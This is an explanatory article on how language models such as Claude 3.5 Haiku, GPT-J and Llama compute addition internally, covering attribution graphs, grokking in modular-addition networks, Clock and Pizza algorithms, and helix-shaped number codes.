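This rule has no step for carrying. For example, 36+59 = 95 and 31+54 = 85 both add a number in the thirties to one in the fifties, so the operands' tens digits alone don't determine the tens digit of the sum. Column addition accounts for the difference by carrying from 6+9. Haiku's rough path instead has to reflect that 36 and 59 are somewhat larger than 31 and 54, respectively, which requires representing the operands more precisely than their tens digits, but not exactly.

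The margin of 5 stays the same however large the numbers are. An estimate that is 4% too low is good enough for 95, but for 950 it would be off by 38 and give the answer 910. A model that used only this rule would need more precise estimates for longer numbers, or additional paths for the middle digits.

When the estimate is off by between 5 and 15, the rule predicts an answer that is wrong by exactly ten. Neither paper reports such errors, and Haiku got all the two-digit additions right. Ameisen and colleagues also studied a smaller 18-layer research model with similar but less precise features, which scored 98.6%. They suggest that the imprecision may explain the lower score, but they don't report how many of its wrong answers were off by ten. Even errors of ten would not show that a model used this rule, because dropping a carry in column addition also gives an answer that is ten too low.

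The interventions provide more direct evidence. Inhibiting the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact. Inhibiting the rough features for the two operands weakened the rough path but not the last-digit path. Inhibiting the "6 plus 9" lookup features spread Haiku's answer over a range of about five numbers. A range that narrow contains at most one number with a given last digit, so the remaining size information was precise enough for the rule to work.

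Inhibiting the "ends in 6" features made Haiku confidently answer 98, and inhibiting the "ends in 9" features made it answer 91. In both cases the last digit changed but the tens digit did not. The new last digits are harder to explain. 9+9 would end in 8, but 6+6 would end in 2, not 1, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these digits.

For the nearest-number rule to produce both 98 and 91, the estimate would have to lie between 93 and 96. Below 93, the nearest number ending in 8 would be 88, and above 96, the nearest number ending in 1 would be 101. This range is slightly above 92, but the label "near 92" describes only some of the features that track size. Haiku could also produce both answers by storing a tens digit of 9, so they can't show that it picks the nearest number.

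### Reuse in citations and tables

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active in text with no explicit addition. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical measurements, where Haiku had to predict the minute an observation ended. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and this one began at minute 6, so the likely end was minute 45.

Another example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If a journal published its first volume in 1960 and one volume each year after that, volume 36 should date from 1959 + 36 = 1995. The researchers recognised five features from the plain arithmetic prompts in the graph for this citation. These combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

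Replacing the "6 plus 9" lookup feature with the "9 plus 9" one changed Haiku's prediction from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit of the year. Suppressing the "6 plus 9" feature without replacing it had a weak direct effect on the answer, but the indirect effect through later features was strong enough to change the prediction. This fits the feature's place in the graph as an early step whose result other features pass on.

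The citation result makes it unlikely that Haiku has memorised "36+59=95" as a string of text. It could still have memorised the hundred sums of two single digits, as people do, and Lindsey and colleagues think it has. The graphs don't explain how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a line of code containing "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", which it correctly completed with 27. The features for "4 + 5" promote the answer 9 by default. Here, features that detect the type of expression also let them activate a later step that uses the 9 in the multiplication, so the "4 + 5" features do more than push the model towards an answer. The researchers call this graph "suggestive" of a general strategy in which the same lookup features do the basic sums and other features determine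 how the results are used.

### Haiku's own account of its method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to answer 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. To check whether Haiku used a different method in conversation, the researchers traced the "95" in this exchange too. They found the same operand, lookup and sum features as in the bare problem.

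Haiku's explanation is partly accurate, since it does have a step that combines the 6 and the 9, but the graph contains no counterpart to the carry. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how Haiku learned the two abilities. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe the schoolbook method. Its ability to add came from training that adjusted its weights until the answers were right, without requiring the computation to match those explanations.

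This is a single exchange, and a graph with error terms can't completely rule out a carry that the features fail to represent. Still, it gives good reason not to treat a model's description of its arithmetic as evidence of how the model did the calculation. But when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the written steps can influence the result. In another of the paper's examples, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as its written reasoning stated.

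### How far to trust the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful examples, which they call a biased sample that shows what can happen in a model rather than what usually does. The addition case depends less on a lucky choice of prompt than most of the others, because the operand plots and the weights between features cover the whole range of two-digit problems.

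Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows which information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. On some tasks, this leaves out the most interesting part. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed it copying the letter B but not how it identified 1945 as the correct answer. This omission probably matters less for "36+59=" if attention mainly brings the operands to the "=", as it does in Llama 3 8B.

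A more serious concern is that the substitute may reach Haiku's outputs by different steps. In tests on the 18-layer model, the researchers disturbed the substitute and the original in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the directions of the changes had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the differences grew over further layers. The interventions on Haiku only partly address this concern. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost certain to match the graph, so the informative results are the later effects, especially changes in the answer. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers for an intervention and kept the one with the largest effect.

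The substitute could also make the calculation look more like a lookup table than it is. Training penalises it for using many features at once, which encourages it to divide a continuous pattern into separate pieces. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the calculation, and suggest that some of the less important, roughly periodic features may be by-products of how Haiku represents numbers. The interventions show that size and last digit are largely separable in Haiku, but not whether the last digit comes from a hundred stored pairs or from one mechanism that the substitute has split up.

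### Evidence from open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat these experiments on Haiku because its weights aren't public. Anthropic later released tools for making attribution graphs of open models, and several teams have looked for similar pathways in those models.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tried to reproduce the addition result in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons instead of trained features. It found clean neurons for the sum's last digit and noisier ones for its tens digit or approximate size, which match the final stage of Haiku's two paths. Because these neurons are part of the model itself, they can't be by-products of a substitute model. But the search covered only properties of the sum, so it doesn't show whether Llama has lookup neurons for pairs such as 6 and 9.

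The automatic descriptions of these neurons, which come from examples of ordinary text, rarely mention arithmetic. The description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years such as 2017, and the description of another for sums with a tens digit of 6 mentions Lyndon Johnson, US president in the 1960s. Llama may therefore use some of the same neurons for sums and dates, much as Haiku reuses its lookup feature in citations.

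Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group and name the features in about 200 addition graphs from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to specific digits or symbols in the prompt. Patel and colleagues conclude that the labels were too coarse to reveal the pathways, so this result isn't evidence that the pathways are absent. The labels came from text examples, the same kind of evidence that had misled Ameisen and colleagues about the "6 plus 9" feature.

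We also have less reason to expect an exact path in these graphs. In the two examples that Patel and colleagues show, Gemma is about to write the first digit of the answer, such as the 5 of 519 for 114+405. A rough estimate of the sum is usually enough to choose that digit, and the model can compute the last digit in a later pass.

A revised version of *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) contrasts Haiku's "bespoke" mixture of lookup and estimation with the clean digit-by-digit procedures that small models can learn when trained only on arithmetic. Haiku's method may therefore result more from its training on all kinds of text than from any limit on what transformers can learn.

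Baeumel and colleagues' swaps in Llama 3 8B offer a test of the nearest-number rule that the Haiku experiments don't. When they inserted a last digit of 2 into 347+231 = 578, the answer that gained most was 572. With an estimate of about 578, the nearest number ending in 2 would have been 582, so the result looks more like a stored tens digit than a rough estimate. It's only weak evidence against the rule, though, since any estimate between 567 and 577 would also have led to 572.

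## Small networks trained on modular addition

Almost two years before the study of heuristic neurons in Llama 3 8B, researchers found a compact procedure for addition in the weights of a much smaller network trained on modular addition. Modular addition works like a clock face, where the count starts again after 12. Nine hours after 4 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 4 + 9 is 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. The number of positions on the clock face, here 12, is the modulus.

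In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to answer nearly all the others. The procedure they found in the network needs one formula and five numbers, whereas a lookup table would need 12,769 entries.

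### Adding angles

The network represents each number *a* as an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. On a clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and combines two angles with the identities

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

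sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

Adding 4 and 9 on the clock starts with their angles, 120° and 270°, which give the coordinates (−0.5, 0.87) for 4 and (0, −1) for 9. The first identity gives (−0.5)(0) − (0.87)(−1) = 0.87, and the second gives (0.87)(0) + (−0.5)(−1) = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°, which is the position of 1. The calculation needs no separate step to subtract 12, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

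The network then gives each candidate answer *c* a logit based on cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. On the clock, the neighbouring answers 0 and 2 still score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest competitors score 0.998, so one frequency barely separates them from the right answer. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. On the clock, a second frequency of *k* = 5 makes each step 150°:

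| Candidate for 4 + 9 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead over the closest competitor grows from 0.13 to 1. The heuristics in Llama 3 8B single out 158 in a similar way, but each needs its own description, whereas one formula describes every frequency's contribution, with only *k* changing.

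### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the network's weights into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably present in the vectors for the input numbers, and later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The logits depend on the MLP through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) or sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the MLP's activity along each direction.

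Repeating patterns alone would be weaker evidence. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on ordinary text. Its number vectors had strong peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but a probe could not recover a number's remainder from them better than chance.

But Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly increased the network's loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the right answers. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. The loss should have increased if the network also relied on some other method, so what they removed was probably noise. Replacing the activations of 433 neurons with values from simple single-frequency formulas did not affect accuracy.

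### From memorising to generalising

The network got its training sums right early on but did badly on new ones until it had made about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs). Its accuracy on new sums then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late shift from memorising to generalising "grokking".

To see what happened before the shift, Nanda and colleagues tracked two versions of the loss. Restricted loss measures how well the network does when only the five key frequencies remain in its logits. Excluded loss measures how well it does on the training sums without those frequencies. They divided training into three phases:

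- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** Excluded loss fell together with ordinary training loss, so the network was learning its training sums without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means that the network was coming to depend on the circular procedure. Its ordinary loss on training and new sums hardly changed.
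- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** The memorised solution faded, and performance on new sums improved sharply.

The general procedure thus developed gradually, well before it improved the network's answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, because the circular procedure works with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, their networks did not grok. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

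He, Wang and colleagues (2026) revise this account in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They also describe three stages, but theirs are memorisation and then two stages of generalisation. In their simpler networks, many frequencies grew within each neuron during memorisation, and the neuron's random starting weights largely determined which one became dominant. Weight decay later removed the others. On this account, the memorising network already contains a rough version of the circular solution, so the memorising and circular solutions are less separate than Nanda and colleagues' phases suggest.

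### Clock and Pizza

In June 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn a different procedure. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock. It requires the network to multiply coordinates of *a* by coordinates of *b*, which attention can help with. Using a modulus of 59, they also trained a transformer whose attention gave every token the same fixed weight, so it could only add the two numbers' vectors before the MLP.

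This network used what they called the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

midpoint = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2))

On the clock, the midpoint of 4 and 9 is (−0.25, −0.07), in the direction of 195°. Doubling this angle gives 390°, the same as 30°, so the answer is again 1. The numbers 0 and 1 also add up to 1. Their midpoint is directly opposite, at 15°, and doubling that angle also gives 30°. Each answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, which explains the name.

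For a single frequency, the logits of the two procedures are

Clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.26 for 4 and 9, but 0 for 4 and 10, which are opposite each other. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is also the centre, so the network can't use this circle to tell 3 + 9 from 4 + 10. Circles for other frequencies can help, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from their Pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right.

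Because of the extra factor, the correct answer's logit in a Pizza network should depend on the difference between *a* and *b*. To test for this, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the logit varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio, which they called distance irrelevance, was 0.17 for their example of a Pizza network and 0.85 for their example of a Clock. A second test, gradient symmetricity, checks whether small changes to the two input vectors affect the logits in the same way, as they should if the network just adds the vectors. The scores were 99% for the Pizza and 33% for the Clock.

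As Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from fixed to normal, their networks' results on these tests shifted from Pizza to Clock. But only 34% of their one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones, represented numbers as clean circles. Some of the others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained. Even on this simple task, training often produced something other than the two procedures they could describe.

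They also didn't explain how the MLP doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that each neuron in a Pizza network has its own angle φ on the input side and almost exactly 2φ on the output side. The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

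where φ runs once around the circle and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each neuron contributes something like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. Someone who labelled these neurons one at a time might well describe hundreds of overlapping partial rules, although a single formula generates them all.

For an idealised network of this kind, He and colleagues proved that the sum still leaves false peaks in the logits at 2*a* and 2*b*, half as high as the correct one. For 4 + 9 with a modulus of 23, the highest peak would be at 13, with smaller ones at 8 and 18.

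### Whether one scheme covers both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 together determine its position on a 12-hour clock. The sum of 4 and 9 is 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases, so its position is 1.

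A prime modulus can't be split up this way, so McCracken and colleagues propose an approximate version. For each frequency, neurons respond to numbers that lie near each other on that frequency's circle, and the overlap between these groups identifies the answer. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to stand out clearly grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs followed this pattern.

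Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the pure Clock does not arise in practice. They examined a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues and found that, for one frequency, the inputs to its MLP neurons formed a disc, as in a Pizza network, rather than the circle expected of a Clock. This is good evidence that attention does less of the multiplication than the 2023 accounts suggested.

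The claim that networks with fixed and normal attention are the same is weaker. The theorem that rules out the Clock assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, which excludes the products that a Clock needs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons in networks with normal attention contain a product term. They also found that the two types differed by about 0.77 in gradient symmetricity, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions, though by only 0.02 to 0.07 in where their neurons respond most strongly.

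The tests of Zhong and colleagues are also less specific than they first seemed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that plain MLPs that receive the two numbers side by side score like Clocks on both tests, although they have no attention. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs of this kind with many learning rules. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every network that grokked, which rules out the Pizza but doesn't show that the network multiplies as the Clock was supposed to.

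The learning rule did change how many neurons contributed to the computation, from the equivalent of about 154 to 254 out of 256 in the main comparison. The circular formula explained only 42% to 90% of the variance in the logits, compared with 95% in the network of Nanda and colleagues. But in the two main types of network, the formula alone was enough to answer every new sum correctly. The unexplained part of the standard network's logits also mostly differed between runs, so there is little sign of a second method that the runs share.

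The unified scheme therefore accurately describes what these networks have in common. They all place numbers on circles and add up evidence from several frequencies. The scheme does not specify how a network combines the two angles, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. Whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail an algorithmic description has to include.

The choice of analysis can hide this kind of order, as it did with modular multiplication. Earlier studies found a dense mixture of frequencies in networks trained on that task, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to using a Fourier transform suited to addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remained. The network treats each number as a power of a fixed base and adds the exponents. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product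 is 3⁵, which is 5.

### When training leads to one procedure

Modular addition includes wrap-around by definition, and splitting numbers into tokens can introduce it into ordinary addition too. Fu and colleagues studied this by training 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch on addition alone, using tokens of up to three digits.

When the numbers had up to nine digits, answers could span several tokens. If the last three digits of the two numbers are 700 and 600, the model must write 300 as the final token and add the carried 1 to the token before it. Each output token is therefore a sum, including any carry, modulo 1,000. Fu and colleagues trained models with two optimisers, the methods that turn errors into weight changes, and used two random starting points for each. Both optimisers produced similar number representations, and probes could recover remainders after division by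 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

When both numbers and their sum each fitted into a single token, the addition never wrapped around, and the results varied with the optimiser and the starting point. Probes for remainders stayed near chance. With the AdamW optimiser, the model grokked from one starting point and never generalised from the other. Fu and colleagues conclude that single-token addition allows several strategies, while multi-token addition pushes models towards circular codes. With only two runs per optimiser, it's unclear how often each outcome would occur.

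Even multi-token addition did not always produce these codes. In separate six-digit addition experiments, models learned remainders that matched the number system in base 10 and base 15, but not in base 16. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because 10 and 15 split into factors with no common divisor (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), while 16 does not. That can't be the whole explanation, since 113 doesn't split this way either and Nanda and colleagues' network still learned circular codes.

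These experiments suggest that training is more likely to produce one recognisable procedure when the output format requires modular addition. The sums that Nikankin and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B had single-token answers, the format in which Fu and colleagues found no consistent strategy. But Llama learned from ordinary text, which also contains longer numbers, and pretrained models develop circular codes. We therefore can't tell from the format of the test problems which strategy Llama learned.

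## Circular number codes and a shared addition mechanism in larger models

Networks that learn only modular addition have an obvious reason to place numbers on circles, since their sums wrap around. Ordinary sums don't wrap around. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found circular codes in language models too. Researchers call such a code a Fourier feature. Its period is how far you count before returning to the same point. With a period of 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share one position.

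Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, extra training on additions of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new problems right. For "Put together 15 and 93", some layers raised the logits of all numbers near 108, while others raised those of all even numbers. The researchers then removed either the long waves or the short ones, with periods of about 10 or less, from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both. This table shows the model's accuracy afterwards:

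| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the long waves from the MLPs left the answers off by 10, 50 or 100, but with the right last digit. Removing the short waves from attention left them off by less than 6. The long waves therefore supply the approximate size and the short waves supply the exact remainder, much like the rough and exact paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

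Models seem to learn the circular code from ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on additions alone, it reached only 94.4% accuracy and didn't develop the code. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from scratch, but 100% when it started with the number vectors of a pretrained model. Those vectors also contain other information, so this doesn't show that the circular code caused the improvement.

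As with the LSTM trained on text, the waves alone would be weak evidence of a procedure, because Fu and colleagues found the same peaks in counts of how often each number appears in text. The removal experiments are more convincing because they changed the answers in predictable ways, but Zhou and colleagues ran them only on a model given extra training on addition problems. Nikankin and colleagues raise this point and call the Fourier features "only a partial view" of how models do arithmetic.

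### Numbers on a helix

In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a circular procedure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without further training. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. Nikankin and colleagues had measured only 23% for GPT-J and 30% for Pythia, but they used larger numbers and prompts with no instruction. Kantamneni and Tegmark began their prompts for these two models with "Output ONLY a number." GPT-J and Pythia can therefore add much better than the earlier scores suggest, so it is more reasonable to look for a general method in them.

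Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the vector for a number *a* as

helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …]

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C*, which is the same for every number, converts these nine values into a vector in the residual stream. With only one period, the points would form an ordinary helix, winding around a circle as they move along a line.

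With this code, a model can add 36 and 59 by solving four smaller problems in parallel:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

As in the modular networks, several circles together separate nearby candidate answers better than a single circle does. The numbers 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100, but 36° apart on the circle of period 10 and 180° apart on the circle of period 2.

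To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix for *a*, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to *a* + *b* rose. They compared this with inserting the real vector for *a*. They also compared it with the vector's nine principal components, the nine directions in which the number vectors vary most. These are the results at the best layer for each task:

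| Task | Real vector | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| *x* − *a* = 0, find *x* | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the real vector's effect. A nine-term polynomial had only 37%, and a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect. The fit also worked for numbers the researchers had left out of the fitting. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the circles when it adds.

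The helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation. The result for the equation is the most surprising, because the model only has to repeat *a*. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the number vectors may contain further structure that matters for other tasks.

The researchers also suggest why a model would use circles. A straight line fitted the number vectors in GPT-J almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding numbers by their positions along this line got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Even a small error in position can turn 95 into 94 or 96.

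### Four steps in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn this helix into logits.

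There is good evidence for the second and fourth steps. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all, and 11 of the 20 mainly carried the operands' helices. At some layers, the nine-value helix for *a* + *b* reproduced the state at the final position better than 27 principal components did.

The addition happens in the third step, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they don't know how it works. They suppose that the MLPs use the Clock's trigonometric identity, but they could not isolate that calculation. They still conclude that all three models use the Clock, mainly because a helix for the sum appears at the final position. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a Pizza network also represents its answer on circles, and a table that stores the remainder for each pair of digits could do the same.

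Their analysis of single neurons is also inconclusive. They found that 4,587 neurons, about 1% of GPT-J's total, were enough for the model to answer 80% of prompts correctly when all the others were set to their average values. They then approximated each neuron's input as a combination of linear and periodic functions of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Replacing the real inputs with these approximations preserved about 75% of the performance.

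The neurons clearly read from the helix, but this description of them isn't compact. It has 27 adjustable values per neuron, or about 124,000 in total, for a task with 10,000 possible addition problems. Yip and colleagues found a rule relating the Pizza network's neurons to one another, so one formula covered them all. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no such rule for GPT-J.

GPT-J's mistakes provide separate evidence. When it answered with a wrong number, that number was ten too low 46% of the time and ten too high 28% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last step. The strongest wave in GPT-J's logits usually has period 10, so it also raises the logits of the numbers ten above and ten below the correct answer. A dropped carry would also make an answer ten too low, but only if the last digits add up to 10 or more, and such sums were not significantly more common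 among the answers that were ten too low than among the other errors.

The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three at addition. A helix for the sum explains less of its state at the final position. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method, perhaps because its MLPs are designed differently from GPT-J's.

### From August to February

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues published a more detailed study of Llama, using questions such as "What month is six months after August?" According to the study, Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models place the months on a circle, so a model could instead answer by moving halfway around that circle, which would be modular addition with a period of 12.

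They first used distributed alignment search to locate the addition. At the final position, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months between two questions with success rates of 93% and 98%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could now swap the answer. Questions about weekdays and hours and plain additions followed the same pattern. The circle of months did not appear at this position until layers 22 to 25, too late to have been used for the addition.

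If the state after layer 18 represents 14, it should also work in a plain addition problem. When the researchers copied it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, Llama tended to answer 14. Across all such swaps, Llama gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different numbers, which a circle of 12 months could not distinguish because both sums correspond to March.

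Swaps in the other direction also worked. Copying the state from "6+8=" into a question about months made Llama output "February". At layer 18, these swaps gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they succeeded about as often as Llama answers ordinary month questions correctly.

The swaps also help explain Llama's mistakes. It was always right about months when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. When it gave the wrong month, copying the state into an addition still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so Llama had often added correctly but failed to convert the result into a month.

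We would expect a circular code to produce the answers that were 100 too high, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle that Feucht and colleagues found (the periods were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100). They suggest that Llama does not need to represent the hundreds in questions about dates and times, where the sums are small.

To test the circles directly, they trained probes on plain additions to read a sum's position on each circle, then used the probes to change those positions during other questions. In "four months after March", for instance, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked well on average, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size, and it largely failed for some questions, such as "three months after January". The circles therefore influence the answer but don't determine it alone. *A Geometric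 Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from Goodfire, where some of the researchers work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues next looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to the part of the residual stream that holds the sum. Using a cut-off chosen by eye, they found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. The same search for months, weekdays and hours found subsets of these 28, apart from one extra neuron for hours.

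They then set the activations of these neurons to zero, and separately did the same to all the other MLP neurons in the layer:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

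The 28 neurons thus account for most of what the layer's MLP contributes to addition. Every other layer remained intact, so this doesn't mean that Llama can add with only 28 neurons.

The neurons form groups, one for each period. As the sum grows, the activation of a neuron in the period-5 group rises and falls every five numbers, and the neuron writes to the period-5 circle. Each neuron's contribution is like an arrow on that circle, and the group's arrows add up to one that points to the remainder when the answer is divided by 5. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, so the combined arrow points to 2.

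Two of the 28 neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Setting only these two to zero shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, such as from July to June or August. We would expect this if the smallest circle separates neighbouring numbers.

These neurons also provide a clue about the step missing in GPT-J. Neurons in Llama multiply two separate readings of the residual stream. In questions about hours, one neuron's first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Both are high for "six hours after 15:00", where the sum, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. The Clock needs products like this, with one factor from each number.

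In problems about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons split the two numbers between their two readings in this way. In plain addition, none do, because both readings respond to both numbers. Feucht and colleagues therefore come closer than Kantamneni and Tegmark to showing how neurons combine two numbers, but they don't show that Llama uses the Clock for plain addition.

Their account has other gaps. When only the 28 neurons remained in layer 18, most of the new addition errors involved two large numbers, so the search probably missed neurons with long periods. They did not study how Llama converts 14 to February, and they could not work out how it numbers the weekdays. The swaps worked best with Monday as 5, but changing the circles worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2.

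### A newer model with a less circular code

Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, and there is some evidence that other models rely less on circles. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, examined Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that writes numbers one digit at a time. In layer 43 of 48, they found 22 coordinates that largely controlled the model's answers to addition and subtraction problems. The 11 most circular of these accounted for only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

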